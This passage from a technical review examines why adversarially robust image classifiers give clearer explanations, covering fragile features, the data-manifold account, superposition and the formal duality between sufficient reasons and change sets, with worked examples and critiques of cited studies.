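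The assumption that data can occur everywhere is also unrealistic for images, because real photographs fill only a tiny part of the input space. An attacker can change an image in directions that lead away from real photographs, and the training data hardly restrict the gradient in those directions.

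## Theory from common causes: the shape of the data and the network's internal features

The geometry of an attack can explain why a robust network's saliency map is sparse or evenly spread, but not why it resembles the object in the picture. Two other accounts propose a common cause of robustness and clearer explanations. In the first, robust networks react less to changes that lead away from realistic images, so their gradients contain mostly realistic structure. In the second, networks store more features than they have neurons, so the features interfere with one another. This interference makes the network easier to attack and its neurons harder to interpret.

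### Predictive but fragile features

The first account builds on research into which patterns networks learn. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, treat a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number. With labels $y$ of +1 or −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst permitted change:

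$$\mathbb{E}[y f(x)] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta} y f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

Fragile features meet the first condition but not the second. To show that networks use them, Ilyas and colleagues altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly, until an ordinary network put it in a randomly chosen class, and relabelled it as that class. The new training set looks mislabelled to a person, but a network trained on it classified 63.3% of normal test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% by chance. In a second version, all images from the same original class were given the same wrong label, so every dog might be labelled "horse". The features that people recognise then pointed to the wrong answer, but accuracy was still 43.7%. The slight changes must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real images.

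If a network relies on patterns that people can't recognise, an explanation can't be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. Adversarial training discourages the network from using fragile features, so it should improve robustness and make faithful explanations easier for people to understand.

Ilyas and colleagues prove a version of this for two classes with normally distributed features, centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$ with covariance $\Sigma$. The gradient of the best classifier is proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. Suppose one feature averages ±1 with a standard deviation of 1, and another averages ±0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Both are equally informative, but an attacker has to move the second by only 0.2 to turn a typical value for one class into a typical value for the other. The gradient is (1, 10), which is 79 degrees away from the line between the class centres.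 Training against attacks of limited straight-line length replaces $\Sigma$ with

$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{4}\Sigma^2},$$

where $\lambda$ falls as the attack limit rises. With $\lambda = 4$, the gradient becomes about (0.69, 0.33), and the angle shrinks to 20 degrees. The general theorem is weaker than this example, since it guarantees a smaller angle only for the worst possible position of the class centres.

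Fragile features don't explain every attack. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) compared each attacked network with four others that differed only in their random starting values. If an altered image also changes the other networks' outputs, the attack probably uses a feature of the data. Otherwise, it exploits a blind spot of one network. When they designed attacks not to affect the other networks, about 86% of the altered images were classified correctly again after random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes, compared with about 5% for ordinary attacks. Weak attacks often exploited blind spots, while stronger ones mainly used fragile features. Adversarial training helped against both, so the clearer gradients it produces could partly come from removing blind spots.

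Ilyas and colleagues also built a training set meant to contain only the features that a robust network uses, and found that ordinary training on it produced some robustness. Crawford and colleagues repeated this and got a robust accuracy of 2.0% with perturbations limited to 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They found that the supposedly robust images still contained fragile features.

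### Do gradients highlight the features that matter?

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested whether pixels with large gradients carry more information about the class. They kept only the k% of pixels with the largest gradients in each image, blanked out the rest, trained a new network on the resulting images and measured its accuracy. They did the same with the k% of pixels with the smallest gradients and subtracted the second accuracy from the first. A positive difference means the gradient ranks informative pixels higher.

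For ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the difference was negative when fewer than 40% of the pixels were kept, meaning that the pixels with the smallest gradients were more informative than those with the largest. Adversarially trained networks had positive differences on all four datasets in the study, and the difference grew with the attack limit used in training.

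Retraining measures what information the pixels contain, but the original network may not have used that information. Shah and colleagues therefore built images in which only one part, a handwritten 0 or 1, determines the class. The digit is randomly placed in the top or bottom block of the image, and the other block contains a square pattern that is the same for both classes. Ordinary and robust networks both reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the square changed almost no predictions. Even so, the ordinary networks' gradients highlighted both blocks, while the robust networks' gradients highlighted only the digit. When the digit was always at the top, the ordinary networks' gradients also highlighted only the digit. Shah and colleagues call the highlighting of the square block feature leakage, because the gradient for one image also highlights places where the digit appears in *other*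 images.

A simpler dataset shows why robustness can stop the leakage. Each input has ten numbers, all zero except one of the first five, which is +1 or −1 and gives the label. A classifier that adds up the first five numbers is always right, but its gradient is the same at all five positions and doesn't show which one matters. The classifier is also fragile, because changing each of the five numbers by slightly more than 0.2 can flip the sign of the sum. Shah and colleagues prove that a standard network with one very wide hidden layer can have the same uninformative gradient.

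Suppose the classifier treats values between −0.4 and 0.4 as zero and counts only the amount by which a number exceeds these limits. This threshold lets it withstand changes of up to 0.4 per number and also makes its gradient zero everywhere except at the position that matters. In the experiment, a network trained against changes of 0.35 had gradients that singled out the right position, as this argument would suggest. How adversarial training prevents leakage in deeper networks is still an open question.

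### Directions along and away from the data

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) offers a more general explanation based on the data manifold, the curved surface that realistic images form within the space of all possible images. This surface is like a sheet hanging in a room, except that it has many dimensions, though far fewer than there are pixels. Moving along it changes one realistic image into another, for example by turning a dog's head, while moving off it adds something that doesn't occur in photographs, such as a faint pattern of static.

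Any small change to an image has a part along the manifold and a part at right angles to it. Let $P_x$ be the projection onto the flat surface that touches the manifold at image $x$, let $u$ be random noise, and let $u_{\text{off}}$ be the part of the noise at right angles to that surface. Srinivas and colleagues call a model $f$ off-manifold robust if the first of these ratios is small, and say that its gradients are aligned with the manifold if the second is small:

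$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\big]}, \qquad \frac{\lVert \nabla f(x) - P_x\nabla f(x)\rVert^2}{\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert^2}.$$

They prove that the two ratios are equal for very small Gaussian noise. A tiny input change $u$ changes the output by $\nabla f(x)\cdot u$, so the average squared change is proportional to the squared length of the gradient. If the noise is only off the manifold, only the off-manifold part of the gradient affects the output. For example, if the gradient has length 3 along the manifold and 4 at right angles to it, both ratios are 16/25, or 64%. If training reduces the off-manifold length from 4 to 1, both ratios fall to 10%.

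The theorem holds for any model with a gradient, but its sense of "robust" is narrow. Multiplying the gradient by ten makes the model ten times as sensitive but leaves both ratios unchanged, so a model can have perfectly aligned gradients and still be easy to attack along the manifold. For larger noise, the result would also require assumptions about how sharply the manifold curves.

### Signal, distractor and two hypotheses

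A gradient that follows the manifold could still highlight the wrong part of an image, such as the grass behind a dog. Srinivas and colleagues therefore divide each image into a signal that carries information about the class and a distractor that is statistically independent of it. If cats and dogs appear in front of the same kinds of background, the animal is the signal and the background is the distractor. Formally, they look for the mask that keeps the fewest pixels while leaving no information about the class outside it.

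They prove that the gradients of the best possible classifier, which outputs the true probability of every class, lie on the signal manifold. Changing a distractor doesn't change those probabilities, so it doesn't change the classifier's output. The proof adds slight noise to the data so that it covers all possible images, because the classifier would otherwise be undefined on unrealistic ones.

Two further steps connect these theorems to real networks and human perception, and both are hypotheses:

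- Gradients look meaningful to people exactly when they lie on the signal manifold.
- Networks trained to be robust are less sensitive to changes off the signal manifold.

The second is surprising, because the usual robustness methods treat all directions alike. Srinivas and colleagues explain it using the penalty on large gradients, which splits into two parts:

$$\lambda\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2 = \lambda\lVert\nabla^{\text{on}} f\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert\nabla^{\text{off}} f\rVert^2.$$

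To tell classes apart, a network's output has to change along the manifold, so reducing the first part eventually lowers accuracy. The second part can shrink without this loss, because there are no training images off the manifold. This argument gives good reason to expect the effect but doesn't prove it. They acknowledge that it concerns the data manifold, while the hypothesis is about the signal manifold.

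The division into signal and distractor isn't always useful. In ordinary digit images, the background is blank and the whole digit is signal. If a dataset mixes wildlife photographs with pictures of deep space, even the background indicates the class. In such cases, the theory doesn't predict that gradients will highlight an object.

### Resemblance rises, then falls

To test the hypotheses, Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with different robustness methods at increasing strengths. They estimated the directions of the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, then measured how much each classifier's output changed when they added noise along the manifold and off it. They measured how realistic a gradient looked by comparing it with the output of a diffusion model. Their similarity score was based on another network's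 internal features and matches human judgements well.

They found three regimes, which appeared with every method:

| Regime | Sensitivity off the manifold | Sensitivity along the manifold | Accuracy on unaltered images | Gradient's resemblance to the diffusion model's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | High | Normal | High | Low |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | Low | Normal | High | Highest |
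| Excessive robustness | Low | Low | Falls steeply | Falls |

On ImageNet images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, resemblance also rose and then fell as robustness increased. On full-size ImageNet it only rose, but those networks came from an existing collection that did not include excessively robust ones. Srinivas and colleagues also added the letter "A" to digit images as a distractor. An ordinary network was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for an adversarially trained network.

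The resemblance score compares the classifier's gradient with the direction that makes an image more probable for its class. This is a weakness because that direction includes realistic changes to the background, which a good classifier should ignore according to the theory. Ganz and colleagues used the difference between two diffusion estimates as a training target. That difference would match the theory more closely because it removes what all classes share.

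Because resemblance rises and then falls as a network becomes less sensitive, it is a limited proxy for robustness in this sense. Suppose the resemblance score is 0.2 for a weakly robust network, 0.5 for a moderately robust one and 0.2 for an excessively robust one. A score of 0.2 then fits both the most and the least sensitive network. Accuracy on unaltered images would help tell them apart, since it drops steeply when robustness is excessive.

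Robust accuracy could behave differently, because it must also fall eventually. A network that gives the same answer for every CIFAR-10 image is completely insensitive to attack, but its robust accuracy is only 10%. Resemblance might still track robust accuracy if both peaked at about the same training strength. Srinivas and colleagues don't settle this, because they compared resemblance with training strength rather than with robust accuracy. Shah and colleagues' score kept rising with the attack limit, perhaps because their networks never reached the excessive regime or because informative pixels don't have to look realistic.

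*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) gives a related explanation, based on the set of all images that a network matches to a concept. For CLIP, which matches images with text, samples from the set for "a photo of a bedroom" looked like noise. In more robust networks, these sets had fewer dimensions and were farther from random images. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) applies the off-manifold account by using adversarially trained networks to guide changes to an image, because these networks' gradients tend to follow realistic directions.

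### Superposition: more features than neurons

The second account concerns a network's internal features, which are directions in the space of neuron activations that each represent something about the input. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons, so their directions can't all be at right angles, and activating one feature partly activates or suppresses others. Individual neurons then respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret.

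Suppose a network has two neurons and three features, stored as arrows of length 1 that are 120 degrees apart. The inner product of any two arrows is −0.5. If the features have strengths $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$, the network reads the first one as

$$r_1 = a_1 - 0.5a_2 - 0.5a_3.$$

If only the first feature is present, with strength 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Replacing negative values with zero recovers (1, 0, 0) exactly. Superposition therefore works well if features rarely occur together.

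An attacker can make them occur together. If the attacker can change each strength by 0.2, they can lower the first to 0.8 and raise the other two to 0.2. The first reading then falls to 0.6, whereas with three neurons and no interference it would fall only to 0.8. The drop is twice as large because the attacker can also use features that should be irrelevant. With more features per neuron, many such small effects can add up.

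### Changing superposition and changing robustness

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in small networks that compress 100 features into 20 neurons and then reconstruct them. They measured superposition as the number of features per neuron, estimated from the weights. Making features rarer increases superposition, which let the researchers control it. Across 30 networks, vulnerability rose with superposition. The correlation was about 0.99 for attacks designed to exploit interference, and an ordinary gradient attack showed the same trend.

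They then reversed the experiment and found that adversarial training reduced superposition in networks trained on equally rare features. In one comparison, the ordinary network had about twice as much average interference between features as the robust one. In these small networks, changing either property therefore changes the other. But superposition wasn't the only factor. Vulnerability dipped when networks stored features in opposite pairs, and robust networks often resisted attacks better than their amount of superposition would suggest.

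The evidence from real networks is less direct. Gorton and Lewis studied ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet to resist attacks of different sizes. They estimated the networks' internal features with sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a layer's activations from a small number of learned directions. Reconstruction was more accurate for more robust networks, which they interpreted as less superposition. It could also be more accurate if robust networks' activations were simpler for some other reason, such as varying along fewer directions.

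A strong gradient attack also raised the average number of active features in the last block of layers from 126 to 351, while a one-step attack raised it only to 128. The increase under the strong attack is consistent with attacks activating many interfering features, but the autoencoder might also need more features for any unfamiliar input. Random noise of the same size would be a useful control. Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition directly in the real network, so the causal evidence that superposition affects robustness comes only from the small networks.

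*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) proposes that adversarial training reduces superposition by removing fragile features, which would connect the two accounts. Elimadi trained similar small networks on 30 strong features, with values of up to 6, and 70 weak ones, with values of up to 0.2. At all four levels of feature rarity tested, the adversarially trained networks dropped all 70 weak features and kept all 30 strong ones. At two of those levels, the ordinary networks kept all 100.

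The experiment's design nearly guarantees this result. The attack's size was 10% of the average length of an input, or roughly 1 to 1.4 with these settings. That is at least five times the largest possible value of a weak feature, so the attack could overwrite any of them. The experiment shows that the mechanism is possible, but not that it explains what happens in image classifiers.

### The arrangement of features matters too

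Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, looked at how interference determines which attacks succeed. Their small networks had to name the class with the most evidence in the input, after squeezing the evidence for all classes through a layer with fewer neurons than classes. For these linear networks, the best attack from class $j$ to class $k$ is

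$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_k - w_j),$$

where $W_e$ maps the input to the narrow layer and $w_j$ is the direction for class $j$ in that layer.

The arrangement of the directions can matter as much as their number. Suppose two neurons store three features. If the three arrows are 120 degrees apart, interference lowers the readings but preserves their order, so it never changes which is largest. If the arrows instead point to (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.71, −0.71), interference can change the order. Strengths of 0.8, 0 and 1 then give readings of 0.09, −0.71 and 0.43, and the network correctly predicts the third class. Raising the second strength to 0.5 leaves the third class with the most evidence, but the readings become 0.09, −0.21 and 0.08. The network now predicts the first class, although the attacker changed only the evidence for the second.

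In experiments, attacks closely matched the predicted direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. This is weaker evidence for superposition than it seems, because the formula for that direction is the gradient of the difference between two scores. A gradient attack on a linear network should follow it with or without interference. A better test is to remove compression by giving the layer as many neurons as classes, and in that case 1,000 attempts produced no successful attack that left the correct answer unchanged.

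The account also helps explain why attacks transfer between networks. In experiments, 5% of attacks on one network worked on another when the training data left the arrangement of features largely to chance, compared with 98% when correlations in the data forced networks into nearly the same arrangement.

Stevinson and colleagues then added a narrow layer to vision transformers. They predicted from the class directions which other classes' scores an attack would raise or lower, and compared the predictions with the actual effects. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 with two neurons in the layer but only 0.16 with ten. Attacks still succeeded with ten neurons, so interference between the class directions can't be the whole explanation. They conclude that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but isn't necessary for it.

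### Robust networks with more features

The strongest evidence against a simple link comes from Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*. They used a sparse autoencoder to estimate each feature's share $p_i$ of a layer's total activation, and calculated the effective number of features as

$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big).$$

Four equally active features give $F = 4$, while four features with activity shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 2.6. Dividing $F$ by the number of neurons gives the amount of superposition. In small networks with known features, this measure correlated at 0.94 with the true pattern.

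Adversarial training sometimes increased superposition, which should not happen if superposition is the main cause of vulnerability. The effect depended on how hard the task was and how large the network was. With two classes, the number of effective features as much as doubled, while with ten classes it fell by up to 60%. Networks with a single hidden layer of 8 neurons lost features, and those with 512 gained them. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their features, while the number in the deepest layers rose up to fourfold.

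This doesn't necessarily contradict Gorton and Lewis. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are much harder for a ResNet-18 to learn than CIFAR-10's ten, so their networks may have had little spare capacity. The two studies also measured superposition differently, and both measures depend on how well the autoencoder finds features. But Bereska and colleagues' results count against the idea that robust networks are easier to interpret simply because they have fewer features. More features could even be harmless if they were arranged so that interference rarely changed the network's answer.

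### Do the two accounts compete?

Srinivas and colleagues explain why attributions over pixels look meaningful, while superposition concerns whether people can understand a network's neurons. These are different kinds of clarity, so a network could have clear saliency maps even if its neurons each respond to several unrelated things.

The accounts can still be different descriptions of the same weakness. In the second arrangement of arrows, the gradient of the difference between the first and third readings is (1.71, 0.71, −1.71). Without interference it would be (1, 0, −1). Interference therefore gives the second feature an attribution of 0.71, even though that feature is irrelevant to which of the other two is larger. Stevinson and colleagues also point out that attacks on superposed features will usually move inputs off the data manifold, because real data rarely activate features in the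 combinations that attackers need.

The wide networks that gained features under adversarial training could help to separate the accounts. If the off-manifold account is right, their pixel gradients should look more realistic as the networks become robust, even as they gain features. If superposition determines how easy neurons are to interpret, their neurons should be harder to understand. Bereska and colleagues measured neither property.

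## Formal logic: explanations and adversarial examples as exact counterparts

The theories so far connect robustness with attributions only approximately, or under assumptions about the network and the data. Researchers in formal logic have proved an exact connection that holds for any classifier, but for a different kind of explanation. Such an explanation is a set of features that guarantees the prediction, rather than a score for each feature.

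### Sufficient reasons and change sets

A sufficient reason is a set of features whose values guarantee a prediction, whatever values the other features take. A change set is a set of features whose values can be changed to alter the prediction while the other features stay fixed. Neither kind of set may contain a superfluous feature, since otherwise the set of all features would be a sufficient reason for every prediction. Researchers call these sets abductive and contrastive explanations, respectively, because they answer "why?" and "why not?".

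For example, suppose a classifier has three features that are each 0 or 1, and it outputs "yes" if $x_1$ is 1 and at least one of $x_2$ and $x_3$ is 1. At the input (1, 1, 1), holding features 1 and 2 fixed guarantees a "yes", and so does holding features 1 and 3 fixed. Changing feature 1 alone gives a "no", and so does changing features 2 and 3 together. The table compares this classifier with three others at the same input.

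| Classifier answers "yes" if | Sufficient reasons | Change sets | Fewest changes that give a "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ and ($x_2$ or $x_3$) | {1,2}, {1,3} | {1}, {2,3} | 1 |
| at least two features are 1 | {1,2}, {1,3}, {2,3} | {1,2}, {1,3}, {2,3} | 2 |
| all three features are 1 | {1,2,3} | {1}, {2}, {3} | 1 |
| any feature is 1 | {1}, {2}, {3} | {1,2,3} | 3 |

In every row, each sufficient reason shares at least one feature with each change set. If they shared none, someone could alter the prediction by changing only features outside the sufficient reason, so it wouldn't guarantee the prediction. Conversely, any set that contains at least one feature from every change set is enough to guarantee the prediction, because the features outside it can't include a complete change set.

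The sufficient reasons are therefore the sets that contain at least one feature from every change set and no unnecessary features. In the first row, such a set needs feature 1 because of {1}, and either 2 or 3 because of {2,3}, which gives {1,2} and {1,3}. The same procedure turns the sufficient reasons back into the change sets, a relationship called duality. It follows that a feature belongs to some sufficient reason exactly when it belongs to some change set, as the overview *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states.

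*The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) shows that if a change set has $k$ features, some adversarial example alters at most $k$ features. Conversely, the $k$ features that any adversarial example alters form a set that can change the prediction. The size of the smallest change set is therefore both the robustness of the prediction and the distance to the nearest counterfactual, when both are measured by the number of altered features.

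Robustness depends on how many sufficient reasons there are and how they overlap, not on the size of a single one, because an attacker has to disrupt all of them. In the first two rows of the table, every sufficient reason has two features, so a user who sees only one explanation can't tell the two classifiers apart. Yet one change is enough to defeat the first classifier, while defeating the majority vote takes two.

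### Which explanations the 2019 theorem covers

*On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) proves a theorem about what it calls absolute explanations, which don't depend on any particular input, though the theorem is often cited for the duality described above. An absolute explanation is a combination of feature *values* that guarantees a prediction wherever it occurs, and a counterexample is one that guarantees a different prediction. The theorem states that every absolute explanation conflicts with every counterexample, in that at least one feature has different values in the two.

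Their running example predicts whether a customer will wait for a table at a restaurant. It has two explanations for "will wait":

- The restaurant has some patrons, and the estimated wait is at most an hour.
- It is the weekend, the restaurant isn't expensive, and the estimated wait is at most an hour.

The first of the three counterexamples is an estimated wait of more than an hour. The other two require that the restaurant is empty or full, rather than having "some" patrons. One also requires a weekday, and the other requires high prices. Each explanation contradicts each counterexample on at least one feature. For instance, the weekend explanation contradicts the high-price counterexample on price.

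A second theorem turns counterexamples into adversarial examples. Given an input, one picks the nearest counterexample, changes the input to match the feature values it specifies, and leaves the other features unchanged. For example, if the input is a weekday at a cheap restaurant with some patrons and a short wait, changing only the number of patrons yields an adversarial example, because the weekday already matches the counterexample.

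The absolute version can give different sets from the version for single predictions. For the classifier "$x_1$ and ($x_2$ or $x_3$)", the absolute version has $x_2 = 0$ and $x_3 = 0$ as a counterexample for every input. At the input (1, 1, 0), $x_3$ is already 0, so the corresponding change set is {2}, and the only sufficient reason is {1,2}. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) proves the duality for single predictions, the version relevant to the robustness of a given input.

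Sufficient reasons can be much harder to compute than change sets. According to the 2020 paper, finding a sufficient reason takes more solver calls than finding a change set. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) shows how to compute all change sets for a decision tree in polynomial time, which isn't possible for the full set of sufficient reasons. According to *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023), computing the change sets and deriving a smallest sufficient reason from them is often faster than searching for that reason directly, even though the derivation is itself NP-hard (no known method is fast in all cases).

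Ignatiev and colleagues also demonstrated the duality on small networks that tell a handwritten five from a six. They made every pixel black or white and let only a patch of 20 pixels vary. For one image of a five, they found 20 explanations of one pixel each and a single counterexample that sets all 20 pixels to the opposite colour. This is the "any feature is 1" row of the table on a larger scale. However, the counterexample may not be an adversarial example in the usual sense. They chose the patch because its pixels should decide between the digits, so an image with all of them changed may really look like a six, in which case the network's new answer would be correct.

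### Adding a distance limit

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, brought the definitions closer to the usual threat model by limiting how far the input can move. A set of features $S$ now guarantees the prediction $c$ for input $x$ if

$$\text{for all } x': \quad x'_i = x_i \text{ for every } i \in S \ \text{ and } \ \lVert x' - x\rVert_p \le \varepsilon \;\Longrightarrow\; \text{the prediction for } x' \text{ is } c.$$

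Change sets get the same limit, and Huang and Marques-Silva prove that the duality still holds.

The procedure for finding a sufficient reason starts with every feature fixed and frees them one at a time. Each time, a robustness checker searches for an adversarial example that changes only the freed features and stays within the limit. If it finds one, the latest feature is fixed again; otherwise it stays free. This takes one query per feature and works with any classifier for which a suitable checker exists.

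One of their examples is a classifier that predicts class 1 if $0 < x_1 < 2$ and $4x_1 \ge x_2 + x_3$. The input is (1, 1, 1), and the limit applies to the sum of the changes. With a limit of 1, $x_1$ has to stay fixed because it could otherwise drop to 0, which changes the prediction. Freeing $x_2$ and $x_3$ is safe because their sum can rise only to 3, and the prediction changes only if it exceeds 4. The sufficient reason is therefore {1}. With a limit of 3, changing any single feature can alter the prediction, so the sufficient reason is {1,2,3}. With a limit of 0.4, no permitted change alters the prediction, so the sufficient reason is the empty set.

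The empty set satisfies the definition of an explanation exactly when the model is robust at that input, because the prediction is then guaranteed with no feature fixed. The largest limit at which the explanation stays empty gives the distance to the decision boundary, which is 0.5 in the example. Huang and Marques-Silva sometimes describe an empty explanation as the absence of an explanation, and *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (2024) also treats the lack of adversarial examples as a special case of the duality.

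This is the most exact link between explanations and robustness so far, but it doesn't provide a proxy that takes little compute. To find out whether the explanation is empty, the checker must search for adversarial examples with every feature free, which is the original robustness problem. Computing a non-empty explanation then takes further queries. An ordinary attack can't replace the checker, because a failed attack doesn't prove that a feature is safe to free.

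Huang and Marques-Silva tested the method on 45 networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, each with five inputs and 300 ReLU neurons. Earlier exact methods, which had no distance limit, could handle about 20 ReLU neurons. Computing an explanation took between 1.5 seconds and 4.8 hours. If a query timed out, the method kept the feature fixed, so the guarantee still held but the explanation might include unnecessary features.

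Their detailed results also show why the size of a non-empty explanation is a poor measure of robustness. Of 135 inputs, 30 had an empty explanation at a limit of 0.1 and 63 at the smaller limit of 0.05, as expected. (One input is listed as robust at 0.1 but not at 0.05, which must be a mistake.) Yet for several inputs, the explanation had more features at the smaller limit, in one case four instead of two. This can happen because the procedure frees features in a fixed order, and freeing an early one can make it necessary to fix several later ones.

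### No superfluous features or the fewest features?

Even when an explanation has no superfluous features, a smaller one may exist. If {1} and {2,3} both guarantee a prediction, a procedure that frees feature 1 first will end up with {2,3}. The smallest explanation is easier to read, but finding it is much harder. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026, *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*) explain that finding it for general neural networks can take exponentially many robustness queries, each of which is itself NP-hard.

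Additive networks are an exception. They compute a separate function of each feature and add up the results, so each feature has its own worst-case effect on the score. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) reduces the queries needed for these networks to a logarithmic number. Refaeli and colleagues show that the problem is as hard as it is for general networks once a network combines even a small, fixed number of features at a time. They still found efficient methods for two restricted cases, one of which is when few of these combinations overlap.

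In an additive network, the features' worst-case effects determine both the smallest sufficient reason and the smallest change set. Suppose the score is 10 points above the threshold and four features could lower it by at most 7, 4, 3 and 2 points. Fixing the strongest feature guarantees the prediction, because the others can remove only 9 points. Changing the two strongest can remove 11 points, which is enough to alter the prediction. If each feature could remove 4 points instead, the total would be the same, but the smallest sufficient reason would have two features and the smallest change set three. The more even model is therefore harder to attack by altering a few features and has a longer explanation. Melis and colleagues expected this pattern in malware detectors, and here it follows exactly, provided that the features act separately and the score and total effect stay the same.

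### Larger networks

*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* by De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) covers the largest networks so far. Their method, FaVeX, reuses work from one query in the next, since consecutive queries often differ by a single pixel. It also searches for new adversarial examples close to where the previous search ended. The table shows averages for images of handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels each.

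| ReLU neurons | Limit per pixel | Pixels in explanation | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 | 71 | 21 seconds |
| 100 | 0.2 | 83 | 48 seconds |
| about 25,000 | 0.25 | 255 | 10 minutes |
| about 230,000 | 0.25 | 457 | 74 minutes |

The two larger networks had special training that makes them easier to verify, and their explanations are of a different kind. The last row covers only three images. With the standard definition, the search on the largest network took about four hours per image and left 452 pixels in the explanation. The checker found no adversarial example for any of these pixels, so the search had not shown that any of them was necessary.

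De Palma and colleagues therefore put pixels into three groups: those the checker proves safe to free, those for which it finds an adversarial example, and those it can't decide. They let the undecided pixels vary in later queries, which makes adversarial examples easier to find. On the largest network, this identified 207 pixels as important and left 249 undecided. The result is more informative, but it depends on the checker's abilities as well as on the network.

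They also use explanation size to compare the robustness of two networks. On traffic signs, explanations had 287 pixels for the network with 100 ReLU neurons and 352 for the one with 20, even though the larger network's limit was twice as high. They conclude that the larger network seems more robust. This is plausible, but the larger network had the longer explanations (852 pixels against 737) when they checked the pixels in an older method's order.

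*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) saves time by freeing many pixels at once. Pixels that are each safe to free alone may not be safe to free together. In the classifier "$x_1$ and ($x_2$ or $x_3$)", for example, either feature 2 or feature 3 can be freed safely, but not both. FAME calculates an upper limit on how much each pixel could reduce the gap between the predicted class and the other classes, and frees pixels as long as their limits add up to less than the gap. It then recalculates the limits with more pixels settled, and can often free others.

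The table compares FAME with VeriX+, an earlier method that uses an exact checker. Each cell gives the number of pixels in the explanation and the time in seconds.

| Network | VeriX+ | FAME |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 / 13.9 | 225 / 8.8 |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 / 56.7 | 122 / 5.6 |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 / 56.2 | 333 / 5.3 |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 / 185.0 | 322 / 7.4 |

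FAME was faster every time and gave smaller explanations on three of the four networks, although its approximate calculations can leave unnecessary pixels in the explanations. On a small residual network for CIFAR-10, the exact methods ran out of time or memory, while FAME took about 32 minutes per image. Without its extra step, FAME freed an average of 476 of the 1,024 pixels. The extra step should only free more pixels, but Boumazouza and colleagues report an average of only 241 for the full procedure, so the two averages probably cover different images. By either figure, more than half of the image stayed fixed.

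Exact explanations are much easier to compute for other kinds of model. For random forests trained on a census dataset with 12 features, *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023) reports exact explanations that average 5.6 features and take 0.19 seconds each to compute.

### What the guarantee is worth

The formal approach is already practical for tabular data and models such as decision trees and random forests. An analyst can learn which features guarantee a decision and, from the smallest change set, how many features an attacker would have to alter. The answer doesn't depend on a choice between gradients, LIME and SHAP, as a saliency map does, though other choices still affect it, such as the distance limit and the order in which the procedure frees features.

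Computing explanations takes much longer for image classifiers. De Palma and colleagues need about an hour per image for a network that is small by current standards, and their experiments cover only ReLU networks without feedback connections. The explanations are also large, and De Palma and colleagues themselves call an explanation that covers much of a digit too coarse to be meaningful. Explanations may be large partly because the guarantee has to cover every permitted combination of pixel values, including static that no photograph contains. An explanation that only had to hold for realistic images might need far fewer pixels.

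The guarantee also doesn't ensure that people understand the explanation. Boumazouza and colleagues argue that explanations guaranteed to be correct can be compared only by size, and that smaller is always better. However, the students in Bhusal and colleagues' study found some sparse saliency maps incomplete, so the shortest list of pixels may not be the clearest. De Palma and colleagues show a digit in which the pixels marked as important suggest how it could turn into another digit. This is promising, but they didn't test whether such explanations help people predict what a network will do.

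## Tests on other kinds of data, and what a general theory must predict

The duality between sufficient reasons and change sets holds for any classifier, but most of the evidence on attributions comes from photographs. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* warns that robust features in other kinds of data need not match patterns people recognise, but the support for this is thin. Two of the three works the review cites, by Jia and Liang (2017) on reading comprehension and Carlini and Wagner (2018) on speech recognition, are about attacks rather than explanations. The third, by Zhou and colleagues (2025), is about convolutional networks for engineering. Experiments on text, tables, graphs and X-rays are a better guide, and their results are mixed.

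### What changes outside photographs

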